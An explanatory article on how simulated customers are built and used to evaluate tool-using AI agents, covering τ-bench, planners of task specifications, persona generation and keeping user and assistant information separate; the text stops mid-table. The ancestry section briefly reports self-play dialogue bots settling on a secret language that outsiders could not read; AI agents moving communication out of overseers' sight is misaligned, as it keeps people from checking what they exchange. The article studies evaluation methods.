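# Simulated users and assistants in the evaluation of tool-using AI agents

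## What a simulated tool-use dialogue is and why evaluators use one

A simulated tool-use dialogue is a conversation between an assistant and a simulated customer, both played by language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The assistant answers messages and can call tools, which are functions that look up an order, cancel a flight or issue a refund. The model playing the customer follows written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. Often the same model plays both parts, in separate calls. Developers of customer-service agents run hundreds of these conversations before real customers use the assistant, then check whether each simulated customer got what they wanted.

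A fixed list of user messages, sent in order whatever the assistant replies, would be a simpler test, but it can misjudge the assistant. ADK's *User simulation*, a documentation page for Google's Agent Development Kit, gives the example of an agent that needs two values from the user and may ask for both at once or one at a time. Whoever writes the script has to guess which. If the assistant does something else, or asks in a different order, the scripted message answers a question that nobody asked, and a good assistant can fail. A script can also help a careless assistant pass by supplying a detail it forgot to request.

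Evaluators long avoided the problem by giving the model a conversation history written by people and grading its next reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that such tests don't measure performance over a whole conversation, and that later benchmarks with pre-written user messages produced shallow, unnatural exchanges. The objection also applies to tool use. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) points out that two earlier tool benchmarks, API-Bank and ToolTalk, test on "off-policy" dialogues, in which the earlier moves are not the tested assistant's own. An assistant tested this way never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

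Following the assistant through its own conversation does change the results. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues of three linked requests, with a simulated user who answered questions and wrote the follow-ups. The best model resolved 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues. Much of that gap is to be expected, since three independent requests with a 69.6% success rate would all succeed about 34% of the time. The stronger evidence is that all nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request, although the simulated user's follow-ups may have been harder.

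Real people can react to what an assistant writes, but testing with them is slow and expensive. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) reported that using GPT-4 to simulate a customer cost about $0.23 per task. Evaluators can also restart a simulated customer from exactly the same instructions as often as they like.

### The parts and the loop

Five parts make up the usual arrangement, and what matters most about them is which information each one gets.

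| Part | Job | Information available to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Fixes who the customer is, what they want and what the database holds at the start | Everything |
| Simulated user | Writes the customer's messages | Its own instruction and the conversation |
| Assistant | Replies to the customer and calls tools | The company's policy, the conversation and tool results |
| Tools and database | Read and change the company's records | The tool call |
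| Scorer | Decides whether the dialogue succeeded | The expected outcome, the final database and the conversation |

The planner produces the task specification, the full record on which one dialogue is based. The planner may be a program, a model or a person.

In an invented example, Nora Field has received a kettle and a desk lamp from two separate orders. Her goal is to return the kettle for a refund to her credit card and to exchange the lamp for the same model in black, or in white if no black ones are left. Her persona, the description of how she communicates, is a person of few words who volunteers no information. The database has no black lamps in stock, but the simulated user's instruction doesn't mention this. The expected outcome is a return request on the kettle order and an exchange request for a white lamp on the lamp order.

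The simulated user opens with "Hi, I need to return a kettle and swap a lamp." The shop's policy requires the assistant to identify the customer before acting, so it asks for an email address, or a name and postcode. The simulated user sends the name and postcode given in its instruction. The assistant then calls one tool to find Nora's account and others to fetch her two orders. The simulated user doesn't see these calls or their results, only the assistant's next message, which asks where the refund should go and which lamp Nora would like instead. It replies, "My card. Same lamp in black." The assistant calls another tool to list the lamp's variants and finds that black is unavailable. It tells the simulated user this and offers white or brass. The simulated user only then uses the fallback in its instruction and writes "White, then."

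The assistant lists the two changes, names the card to be used for the refund and any price difference, and asks the user to confirm. Once the user confirms, the assistant calls the return tool for the kettle and then the exchange tool for the lamp, and each call changes the database. It then reports that both requests have been submitted. The simulated user has nothing left to ask for, so it sends an agreed stop marker instead of a message. The program running the test ends the conversation, and the scorer compares the database with the expected one.

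A different assistant might have checked the stock first and told Nora that the lamp now comes only in white or brass, so black would never have come up. A worse one might have promised her a black lamp, received her thanks, and learned that black was unavailable only when it made the tool call. All of these conversations share the same task specification, but no single list of customer messages fits them all.

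### The design of τ-bench

The rules of Nora's shop come from τ-bench (tau-bench), the 2024 benchmark whose design most later work copies. Yao and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. They model each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the one who acts sees only part of the state. Here the state consists of the database and the user, and the assistant learns about them only by calling tools and sending messages. The same tool call on the same records always gives the same result, but the customer's messages vary randomly because the program samples them from a language model, originally a version of GPT-4. Repeated runs of a task therefore differ in wording but not in what the customer wants, and the benchmark uses them to measure how consistent an assistant is.

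The two domains are a retail shop, with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, and an airline, with 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and 50 tasks. In each domain the assistant receives a policy document. The tools' code enforces some of the policy's rules, such as the rule that a payment method must belong to the customer. Other rules, such as how many free bags a gold member may check, appear only in the document, so an assistant that ignores them can make a forbidden change without any error message. When Yao and colleagues removed the document to measure its effect, the score of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The retail tasks evidently depend on common sense about shops at least as much as on following rules.

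The simulated user works from a hidden instruction, a few sentences long, that mixes persona and goal. In one example, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The policy allows a single return or exchange per delivered order, so a correct assistant explains the limit and quotes $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and Mei picks the return. An assistant that overlooks the limit never triggers the second half of her instruction. A script cannot accommodate conditional wishes like these. The instruction must still allow only one acceptable final database, so that the scorer has a definite result to compare against.

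A conversation ends when the simulated user emits the stop token, a fixed string that the program checks for, or when the assistant has used 30 actions. The 2024 scores are out of date. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announced a successor, put text agents with reasoning at about 85%. Errors in the tasks are a more lasting problem. The airline *Benchmark* page on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The faults in the other tasks include wrong answer keys and keys that require an action the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that may not be cancelled. When the key requires a forbidden action, an assistant that follows the policy fails the task. Sierra has since adopted corrections from outside auditors across its older domains.

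Later benchmarks vary the details. τ²-bench, which Barres, one of its developers, dates to June 2025, adds a telecom domain of 114 tasks in which the simulated user also has tools and can change things on the user's side. In Apple's ToolSandbox, the simulated user ends the conversation by calling a tool, the only one it has, instead of producing a stop token. Nearly all of them keep the same basic design. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes the common pattern as an agent paired with a simulated user that holds the full task, and lists τ-bench, τ²-bench and several others as examples.

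### Stored dialogues and live conversations

Simulation can produce either a stored set of dialogues or a live conversation. To create stored dialogues, a developer has a simulated user talk to some assistant, or has one model write both sides, and keeps the text. In a live conversation, the simulated user talks to the assistant under test, and each message depends on what that assistant has just written. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) lists three uses for simulated users: making synthetic data, training an agent by trial and error, and evaluating an agent. The first requires stored dialogues, and the other two require live conversations.

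A benchmark built from stored dialogues may also advertise simulated conversations, which makes it easy to confuse with a live test. ToolDial contains 11,111 generated dialogues, but according to Gholami and colleagues, it tests a model by giving it the recorded histories and asking it to predict the next action or response. No simulated user is present during the test. People can read and correct stored dialogues beforehand, and every assistant faces the same text. In a live test, the simulated user writes its messages as the conversation proceeds, so they differ for each assistant, and a bad message can cause an assistant to fail even if it did nothing wrong. Developers can save the transcript of a live conversation, but if they replay its user messages to another assistant, the test is no longer live because the messages are fixed in advance.

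### Ancestry

Simulated users are older than language models that can hold a conversation. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) traces them back to the bigram model of 1997, which samples the user's next action according to its probability given the system's last action. Such a user has no lasting goal and may ask for a cheap bar and then accept an expensive one. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) fixed this by splitting the user's state into a goal and an agenda. The goal holds constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to be communicated, with a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator takes its next message from the top, and each system reply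 can add new items. If the system mishears the user and offers a wine bar while asking about price, the simulator puts a correction on top and answers the question about price a turn later. Schatzmann and colleagues trained a dialogue system on tens of thousands of these conversations and then tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 tasks. That is a good result for a system trained only on simulated users, though every task was a search for a venue in one fictitious town.

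The idea of using programs for both sides of a dialogue came partly from games, where an agent can improve by playing itself. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes that this method must be adapted for dialogue because the two parties, unlike Go players, have unequal roles. In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) had an agenda-based user bot and a rule-based system bot produce outlines of conversations, which crowd workers reworded to create a dataset of 3,000 dialogues. In *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021) had both bots learn from scratch in a toy taxi task with two coffee shops. Some pairs settled on a secret language in which the passenger named the wrong shop and the driver went to the right one. This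 happened in 3 of 100 training runs with one algorithm and 16 of 100 with another. Researchers began using prompted language models in 2023, when Terragni and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a goal, two example dialogues and the conversation so far, and asked for the customer's next line. About 30% of its dialogues succeeded, against 83% for an agenda-based simulator. But the dialogue system on the other side was of an older type, and the agenda-based simulator's success rate dropped to 60% when a trained text generator replaced its templates, so part of the gap arose because the system handled freer wording poorly. By 2025, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), most work on the subject told an assistant model to role-play a user without giving it any examples.

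### A standard feature of toolkits

Developers no longer need to build any of this themselves. In ADK, a test case consists of a fixed opening message, a conversation plan and, optionally, a persona. A Gemini model writes the remaining user messages until it produces a stop signal or reaches a limit, by default 20 exchanges. As in τ-bench, the simulated user does not see the assistant's tool calls unless the developer enables this. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* documents a service that also generates the test cases from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, so a team with no customer records can start testing. Its default limit is five turns, just enough for Nora's conversation.

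The practice extends beyond Google. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, packages τ²-bench with its simulated user. With GPT-5 as the assistant and GPT-4.1 as the user, this version gave scores of 82.5% in retail, 58.0% in airline and 93.9% in telecom. The benchmark's own leaderboard lists 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8%, each within one standard error, so reimplementing the loop seems to give similar results. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* offers the 2026 successor in another evaluation toolkit. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommender systems, had only agenda-based users in its first version but now includes two prompted ones, with a prompt inspired by that of Terragni and colleagues. One of them uses a separate prompt to decide whether to continue the conversation.

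Using a simulated user also changes what a developer can measure. ADK's default metrics compare the agent's answer with an expected response, but a live conversation has none, so its documentation tells developers to choose other criteria before running one.

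## How a planner assigns personas and goals

Most planners begin with the shop's tools and rules, pick a change to the database that these allow, and then invent a customer who wants it. They work in this order, rather than starting with a customer and working out the right answer last, because scoring requires an expected outcome. A program can compute that outcome exactly from a list of tool calls but not from a story about a customer.

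*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. The Salesforce team wanted training conversations, not tests, but they used τ-bench's tools and policies, so the method fits Nora's shop closely. It plans the whole task before the first message because writing an entire tool-use dialogue in one go tends to fail. Each turn depends on earlier tool results, so a single invented result can ruin every turn after it.

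### From tools to a checked goal

The planner first has to find tools that belong in the same task. Prabhakar and colleagues draw the tools as a graph, with an arrow from one tool to another when the output of the first can supply an input of the second and the policy allows both together. A random walk along the arrows gives a plausible sequence of tools. In Nora's shop, one path would lead from finding a customer to fetching an order to returning an item. The expected actions need to include only the tools that change the database, such as the return tool. The assistant may look things up in any order.

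A program combines the tools with some policy rules, a sample of database records, a few well-formed example tasks and a persona from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated character descriptions. A language model uses this material to write the customer's instruction, the expected actions and any facts that the assistant must tell the customer.

The expected actions are still only the model's guess, so the pipeline executes each call in the τ-bench environment and records how the database changes. This immediately reveals a wrong tool name or argument. Small test programs, one form of the written policy, then check the whole sequence, because the policy may allow an action on its own but forbid it after another. For example, the shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so a kettle return and a lamp exchange on the same order would each pass alone but fail together. This is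 why the planner has to give Nora two orders.

Running the calls shows that the actions are possible, but not that they are what the customer asked for. A committee of language models therefore compares the instruction with the recorded database changes and decides by majority vote. If a task fails any check, the model that wrote it gets a summary of the faults and tries again, up to three times for retail tasks and five for airline tasks. With this feedback, 70% of tasks were eventually accepted, compared with 28% without it. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because it depends partly on the committee, whose models can misread an instruction in the same way as the model that wrote it.

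Long tasks often fail these checks, so Prabhakar and colleagues build them from short tasks that have already passed. They take two such tasks with the same persona, join the expected actions, rerun the policy tests on the combined list and have a model write one instruction that covers both. Nora's task, for example, could combine a kettle return and a lamp exchange. Rerunning the tests matters because two valid tasks can conflict, as when one returns an order and the other cancels it.

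### The specification behind Nora's conversation

For Nora, the procedure produces the following record. The prices, postcode and order numbers are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Field | Content | Who has it during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that make changes | Return tool and exchange tool | Assistant |
| Policy rules in play | Identify the customer first; one return or exchange per delivered order; get a clear yes before any change | Assistant |
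| Goal | Return the kettle for a refund to her credit card; exchange the desk lamp for the same model in black | Simulated user |
| Fallback | Take white if no black lamps are left | Simulated user |
| Facts the user knows | Her name, Nora Field; her postcode, 60614; both items have arrived | Simulated user |
| Persona | A person of few words who volunteers no information | Simulated user |
| Starting database | Order 1001: kettle, $40, delivered. Order 1002: green lamp, $30, delivered. Same credit card on both. Lamps in stock: white at $30, brass at $36, no black | Assistant, but only through tool calls |
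| Expected actions | Return the kettle on order 1001 to the card; exchange the green lamp on order 1002 for a white one | Scorer |
| Expected final database | A return request on order 1001, an exchange request for a white lamp on order 1002, and no other change | Scorer |
| Facts the assistant must state | None (Mei Davis's task in τ-bench would list two dollar amounts here) | Scorer |
| Ending | Stop marker once the assistant has submitted both requests | Simulated user |

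Much of the difficulty is in the last column. If the simulated user's instruction mentioned that black was sold out, the opening message would probably ask for white, and the test would no longer show whether the assistant checks the stock. If the instruction left out the postcode, the simulated user would have to make one up, and the assistant could not identify Nora. The planner has to give the simulated user every fact that only a customer could supply and withhold those the assistant should find with a tool.

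The record also covers only situations that a competent assistant can reach. The planner gives Nora no instruction for what to do if white is unavailable too, because white is in stock. If an assistant wrongly reports that white is sold out, the simulated user has to improvise.

The last check is to try the task. Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each accepted task up to three times with a simulated customer, and kept the conversations that reached the expected outcome. The success rate at this stage was 67%. Discarding the failures makes sense for training data, because a model would learn from the mistakes in them. It is riskier for a test, because a task that GPT-4o fails may be hard rather than broken, and discarding all such tasks leaves only those GPT-4o could already do.

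### Other places to start

The planner in *ToolFlow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) specifies much less. *ToolFlow* links two tools when they have similar inputs, or when one returns the kind of value that the other requires. Booking a flight and checking the weather both involve a location, for instance, so they are likely to come up in the same conversation. A random walk over these links selects the tools, and GPT-4 then writes a plan listing what the user will ask for at each turn. In one plan, the user books a ticket, then asks for travel advice, then checks the weather in Paris and the exchange rate. The travel advice needs no tool, and plans include such requests by design, as small talk between tasks.

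Removing the plan lowered GPT-4's average rating of the dialogues' naturalness from 3.72 to 3.00, and of their coherence from 3.91 to 3.72. GPT-4 had also written the dialogues, so its ratings are not independent, but an automatic measure of whether each turn follows from the last also fell, from 47.3 to 32.1. Linking the tools mainly made the dialogues more varied. The plan does not include a database. A language model invents the tool results during the conversation, so nobody can compute a correct final state beforehand. This is acceptable for training data, but a test would have no correct final state to score against.

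To test whether an assistant follows its policies, a planner can build scenarios from the policies themselves. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) has a language model extract every policy from the assistant's instructions, rate its difficulty and score each pair of policies from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up together. The planner draws a target difficulty and a starting policy at random. It then adds policies one at a time, and is more likely to pick those that score high with the previous one, until the total difficulty exceeds the target. In the paper's airline example, always taking the highest score led to three policies about modifying a reservation, while ignoring the scores led to largely unrelated policies.

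IntellAgent's published example, event 43, combines the procedure for changing a customer's address with the rule that the assistant must refuse requests about other customers. A model first writes the story with placeholders: user U1 wants to change address A1 to A2 and, midway, asks about a recent order, O1, placed by their spouse, U2. The planner then creates database rows and substitutes their values for the placeholders, so that U1 becomes Emma Jones of 123 Elm Street, Seattle. This is meant to keep the story and the records consistent, but in the finished scenario Emma still wants to move to "A2" because the planner never filled in the new address. The simulated user would have to invent one, so two runs could end with different databases. This does little harm in IntellAgent, where a model judges which policies the assistant broke, but it would make a check of the final database useless.

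IntellAgent also gives the simulated user the relevant database records and a description of what the assistant should do at each step, so that it can stop the conversation when the assistant breaks a rule. This is an odd choice because no customer knows these things, and a simulated user that knows the right answer may steer the assistant towards it. All six models that Levi and Kadar tested scored higher on IntellAgent than on τ-bench in both domains, which is consistent with such steering, though easier tasks would also raise scores.

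Levi and Kadar support the method by showing that the six models' IntellAgent scores correlate with their τ-bench scores at 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. This is encouraging, but six models of such different strength would rank in much the same order on almost any sensible test. Despite the high retail correlation, the gap between the two best models also differs in that domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 18 points on τ-bench but by only 3 on IntellAgent.

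Support teams usually have written procedures, which already contain the branches a conversation can take. In *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents*, Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida (2024) had GPT-4 write procedures for 84 customer problems, such as an order that never arrived, though a company could supply its own. GPT-4 turns each procedure into a flowchart of the assistant's steps, and the flowchart into a graph of messages and tool calls. At some of the assistant's turns, the program inserts an off-topic or hostile customer message. It then samples paths through the graph, favouring nodes it has visited less often so that the sample includes rare branches. GPT-4 writes each path as a conversation, which is stored. In each test, the assistant receives part of a stored conversation and has to produce the next step.

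The graphs seem to be worth the extra work. Human annotators accepted 192 of 217 conversations written from graphs (88%) and 34 of 50 written straight from the procedures (68%). The comparison is slightly biased toward the graphs because annotators had already removed some bad flowcharts, and Arcadinho and colleagues put the adjusted figure at about 78%. The filtering also greatly reduced variety, leaving only 14 of the 84 problems.

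All of these planners invent their customers' problems. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead bases them on real calls recorded by Dialpad, a company that sells business phone and customer-support software. A language model extracted the steps that human agents followed in about 350,000 call transcripts from ten industries. Grouping similar sequences of steps gave 858 clusters, and a model wrote a procedure for each. Automatic checks for missing steps and compliance errors cut the number of procedures to 130, and domain experts kept 80. A model then generated 1,800 scenarios from these, each with a user's objective, starting and target states, expected tool use, an invented identity and a persona such as efficient, frustrated or vague.

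Laskar and colleagues then cut the 1,800 scenarios to 500, keeping the best-rated ones in which GPT-5.5 could produce a successful conversation. This removed impossible tasks, but also possible ones that were too hard for GPT-5.5. The remaining scenarios were still difficult for the 17 models tested. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 45.0% on average across five judges. These pass rates cover only the customer support tasks that GPT-5.5 could handle.

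### Matching the user to the task

In most of these methods, the persona comes from a separate list, and nothing ensures that such a person would have the assigned problem. An early example, *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024), took the age, gender, race, education and native language of 20 real participants and paired each persona with all ten handwritten goals in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Adding these details to the prompt made the simulated users' vocabulary more varied, raising the share of distinct words from 0.28 to 0.61, but more varied wording doesn't make the pairings more plausible.

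*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request that a real person sent to a chatbot, taken from one of two public collections, and has a language model infer who might have sent it. The model picks an occupation (70 options), a personality type (16), a level of technical skill (3) and a field of knowledge (25). Rules exclude contradictory combinations, such as a highly technical job for a user with no technical skill. The model then writes a scenario and a set of "connected memories", which are facts about the user's situation that the simulated user can reveal when the assistant asks. Without these memories, the simulated user would have to invent each answer and might contradict itself later.

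Nora's specification has the same kind of entry in its row of known facts. Lv and colleagues tested how much the memories matter by training a model on conversations generated without them. Its overall score fell from 80.3% to 78.9%, and its task completion from 76.5% to 73.0%. The overall drop of 1.4 points is small compared with the uncertainty in their main comparison, where the estimated gain was 4.1 points, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 6.4.

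Real requests come without a database or a list of correct tool calls, so Lv and colleagues write a separate grading guide for each test task and have a language model apply it. *PersonaForge* has a believable customer but less exact grading than *APIGen-MT*, which creates a customer to fit an exact answer key.

### Planning before the conversation or at every turn

Most of these planners finish before the conversation starts. The simulated user has the whole goal and decides when to mention the lamp, or whether to reveal the fallback. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner running throughout the conversation. The benchmark, from the company Boson AI, involves no tools. It measures whether an assistant offers useful help that the user has hinted at but not requested, so the timing of each hint has to be exact.

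A scenario in *ProactBench* has a surface request and a hidden goal. In one, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of eight weeks of cash and waste figures, but really wants to prepare for a short meeting with the manager and ask for more responsibility. The scenario lists facts that point to this goal, such as the date of the meeting, and a model arranges them into a turn-by-turn outline with at most one main fact per message.

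Before each user message, the planner reads the outline and the conversation so far, then issues an instruction that states the intention, the facts to include and how to behave. A separate user model turns the instruction into a message but does not decide the strategy. The planner's prompt includes the line "You are the director, not the actor" and forbids it to write dialogue.

For Nora, a planner of this kind would receive the assistant's question about the refund and the lamp, then instruct the user model to name the card and ask for black. It would send the instruction to accept white only after the assistant had reported the stock, so the user model could not reveal the fallback too early. The planner could also respond if the assistant wrongly reported that white was sold out, a case that Nora's fixed instruction doesn't cover.

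This control makes comparisons harder, because a planner that reacts to each assistant may give different assistants different information. Harfi and colleagues avoid the problem by running the full loop only once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, and storing the 198 resulting dialogues. The 16 models they compare answer at selected points in these stored dialogues, so the planner adapted only to Gemini. When the researchers regenerated 20 of the dialogues with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the models' overall ranking was similar but not the same, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

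Their outlines also went through a check that tool-use planners could adopt. A model from a different family than the one that wrote the outlines looked for information given to the assistant too early, facts that did not adequately support the hidden goal, and conflicts with the persona. It passed 210 of the 250 outlines. Travel and food scenarios failed more often than others because they tended to depend on current information that the assistant could not get.

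### Persona as a set of numbers

Nora's persona is the single phrase "a person of few words", which leaves much of her behavior up to the model that plays her. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) replaces such phrases with 23 values. The system it describes, built at PayPal, generates each persona in three tiers.

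Six values are demographic categories: jurisdiction, age bracket, channel, device, language proficiency and available time. The planner draws each separately from fixed probabilities, so 40% of users are in the United States and 5% write only basic English.

Twelve values from 0 to 1 describe the simulated user's behaviour, including patience, assertiveness, verbosity and cost sensitivity. Each starts from a base value that the designers set by hand for one of eight named profiles, such as "tech-savvy" or "error-prone". The planner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 and limits the result to the 0 to 1 range. The model playing the user receives a sentence instead of the number, chosen by whether the value is low (below 0.35), medium or high (0.70 and above). For example, high assertiveness becomes a description of someone direct, demanding and possibly blunt.

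The last five values are emotions: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress. The planner draws each from the profile's range and then adjusts it to the situation. A complaint, for example, adds 0.20 to frustration and subtracts 0.15 from trust. If the planner drew 0.25 for Nora's frustration and treated her return as a complaint, her frustration would rise to 0.45, from low to medium. It then stays fixed for the whole conversation, even if the assistant behaves badly.

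The amount of noise is a compromise between varying the opening messages and keeping traits close to the profile. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 12.4% of opening messages were near-duplicates. At 0.15, nearly a third of traits landed outside their intended band. The chosen value, 0.08, gives 3.1% near-duplicates and moves 14.7% of traits to a different band, which is still noticeable for a single user. If Nora's profile set verbosity at 0.30, about 27% of draws would put her in the medium band. A developer who wants to repeat the same test should therefore draw the persona once and store it.

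Seven rules then look for particular pairs of values and, when they find one, add a sentence to the prompt.

| If the persona has | The prompt adds that the user |
|---|---|
| Digital literacy and domain knowledge of at least 0.70 | Asks specific, technical questions |
| Cost sensitivity of at least 0.70 and patience of at least 0.60 | Compares options carefully |
| Risk tolerance of at most 0.30 and compliance of at least 0.70 | Follows procedures precisely |
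| Patience of at most 0.40 and assertiveness of at least 0.60 | Escalates quickly when blocked |
| Verbosity and politeness of at least 0.70 | Explains the context before asking |
| Digital literacy of at most 0.30 and platform trust of at most 0.50 | Double-checks every step |
| Slang and emoji use of at least 0.70 | Writes casually, in shorter turns |

Khedar and colleagues call these correlation rules, but the hand-set profiles determine which traits occur together, and the rules only describe the result in words. The rules also sometimes conflict with the rest of the prompt. A user with a patience of 0.38 and an assertiveness of 0.65 counts as medium on both scales, but a rule adds that the user "escalates quickly". For a polite, talkative user who likes slang and emoji, the prompt calls for both more context and shorter turns.

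The personas affect results. Over 49,331 conversations, assistants achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with the budget-conscious profile and 67.0% with the easiest one, a difference of 15.8 points. Khedar and colleagues interpret this difference as a faithful picture of real customers, some of whom are easier to serve than others. But they acknowledge that people have not yet judged how realistic the simulated users' messages are, so the study cannot distinguish a difficult personality from a badly played one. Either way, an assistant's score depends heavily on the mix of personas, and scores from different mixes are not comparable.

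A separate setting controls how clearly the user phrases the request, from "Dispute this charge" to "something's not right with my account". Khedar and colleagues' figures show that vague phrasing lowers scores more when the user also makes mistakes. Going from simple to vague phrasing lowers scores by 17 points for tech-savvy users and 25 for error-prone ones, so the gap between these two profiles grows from 11 points to 18. This contradicts their conclusion that persona and phrasing are independent, which they base on a drop of 15 to 18 points whatever the persona.

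### Where planning fails

Suppose the planner had forgotten Nora's fallback. The assistant would offer white or brass, and the simulated user would pick one. If the user picked brass, the assistant would be marked as failing even though it had done nothing wrong. Running the expected actions would not reveal this fault, because it shows only that those actions work, not that all others are wrong. The policy tests would also pass. To catch the fault, the planner could also run the alternatives (an exchange for brass, or no exchange) and confirm that the instruction excludes each of them.

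Comparing final databases lets the assistant reach the goal in different ways. Tests that compare each reply with a stored one are stricter. In the tests by Arcadinho and colleagues, GPT-4o got 88.9% of individual steps right but only 14.1% of entire conversations. They acknowledge that some replies and actions marked wrong may have been acceptable, so the second figure probably understates what the model can do.

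A persona can also change the task after the planner has computed the answer. In the three-tier system, a user in India gets a prompt that mentions familiarity with UPI, an Indian payment system. With that persona, Nora may ask for her refund through UPI, although her account holds only a credit card. If the white lamp cost $6 more, a budget-conscious Nora might refuse the exchange, and an impatient one might leave before confirming anything. In each case, the expected database could be wrong even though the assistant behaved well.

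Fixing the goal first is meant to let the persona affect only wording. *ProactBench* shows that this separation is hard to maintain. Its planner doesn't see the user's communication style during the conversation, so the style can't influence the scoring criteria. But the model that wrote the outlines did see the style, because a user limited to 25 words per message can't reveal facts as fast as one allowed 100. The style therefore also affects when the assistant learns those facts.

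The hardest fault to detect is a missing test. A planner that starts from tools that change the database produces customers who want those changes, and has no natural way to produce one who wants something else, such as a kettle repair. IntellAgent does better because it uses policies, which include prohibitions, but it relies on a language model's guess about which problems occur together. Levi and Kadar suggest estimating this from real conversations instead. Tests built from real conversations can still leave out unusual cases. Dialpad's pipeline uses one model-written workflow to represent each cluster of similar calls, so an unusual call is either absorbed into the nearest common cluster or discarded with the 778 clusters that didn't make the final 80.

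## How one model plays both user and assistant

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so everything it uses to write a message has to be in the text that the program sends. The same model can play Nora in one call and the shop's assistant in the next, as long as each call contains only what that side may see. Alternatively, the program can send the full task specification once and have the model write the whole conversation in a single output. This is simpler, but the model can then see the shop's database when it writes Nora's messages.

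### Who sees what

Let $x_U$ be what only the user knows (for Nora, her goal, fallback and postcode) and $x_A$ what only the assistant has (the policy and the tool results). Let $u_t$ and $a_t$ be the user's and the assistant's messages in exchange $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ all the messages before it. In one-pass generation, a model with output probabilities $p$ writes a dialogue $d$ of $T$ exchanges with probability

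$$p(d \mid x_U, x_A) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_U, x_A)\; p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, x_U, x_A)$$

This is only the chain rule of probability, so it also holds if the model writes the messages in separate calls, provided every call includes both $x_U$ and $x_A$. Turn-by-turn role-play removes one term from each factor:

$$q(d \mid x_U, x_A) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_U)\; p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, x_A)$$

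Both formulas contain the same $p$. A developer with two different models would write $p_1$ for the user and $p_2$ for the assistant, but the terms to the right of each bar would not change. Two models that both receive the full specification therefore have the same problem as a single writer, while one model with two separate sets of instructions avoids it. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a framework for generating dialogues from personas, shows formally that role-by-role generation can reproduce any one-pass method under matching settings. So splitting the roles is no improvement by itself, but it lets the developer withhold information from one of them.

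When the two roles have separate information, the simulated user opens with "Hi, I need to return a kettle and swap a lamp", because it has no order number to give. A model that writes both sides has access to orders 1001 and 1002 and the stock list, so it might open with "I'd like to return the kettle from order 1001 and swap the lamp from order 1002 for a white one." Real customers do quote order numbers, so this message looks normal, but the assistant no longer has to find the orders, ask which lamp Nora wants or discover that black has sold out. Information can also leak from the user's side to the assistant's. The model has access to the fact that Nora will take white, so its assistant may offer her white and never mention brass.

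The order numbers are easy to catch because they appear nowhere in Nora's instruction. The white lamp is harder to catch because her instruction gives white as the fallback. She knows everything in the message, but she has no reason to choose white yet. A developer could detect this kind of leak by generating the opening many times with and without the stock list and comparing how often Nora asks for white.

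Recent experiments with pairs of agents let only messages pass between them. In *Echoing* (2025), neither agent can see the other's tools, tool results or reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) likewise generates the other speaker's reply in a separate request and keeps the first model's reasoning private. Reasoning should be hidden too because many models now write long notes before they answer, and an assistant's notes about stock would reveal as much to the simulated user as the stock list.

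### Scripts and separate agents

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for one model to play both characters in a conversation. The conversations were based on Sotopia, a set of 90 social scenarios and 40 characters in which each character has a private goal, such as buying a $100 chair for $80. In "script" mode, the model was given both goals and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, it wrote each character's messages in separate calls that included only that character's goal. The intermediate mode, "mindreaders", also used separate calls but included both goals in each. Zhou and colleagues generated 450 conversations per model and mode, and GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

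| Mode | Goals visible to the writer of each message | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
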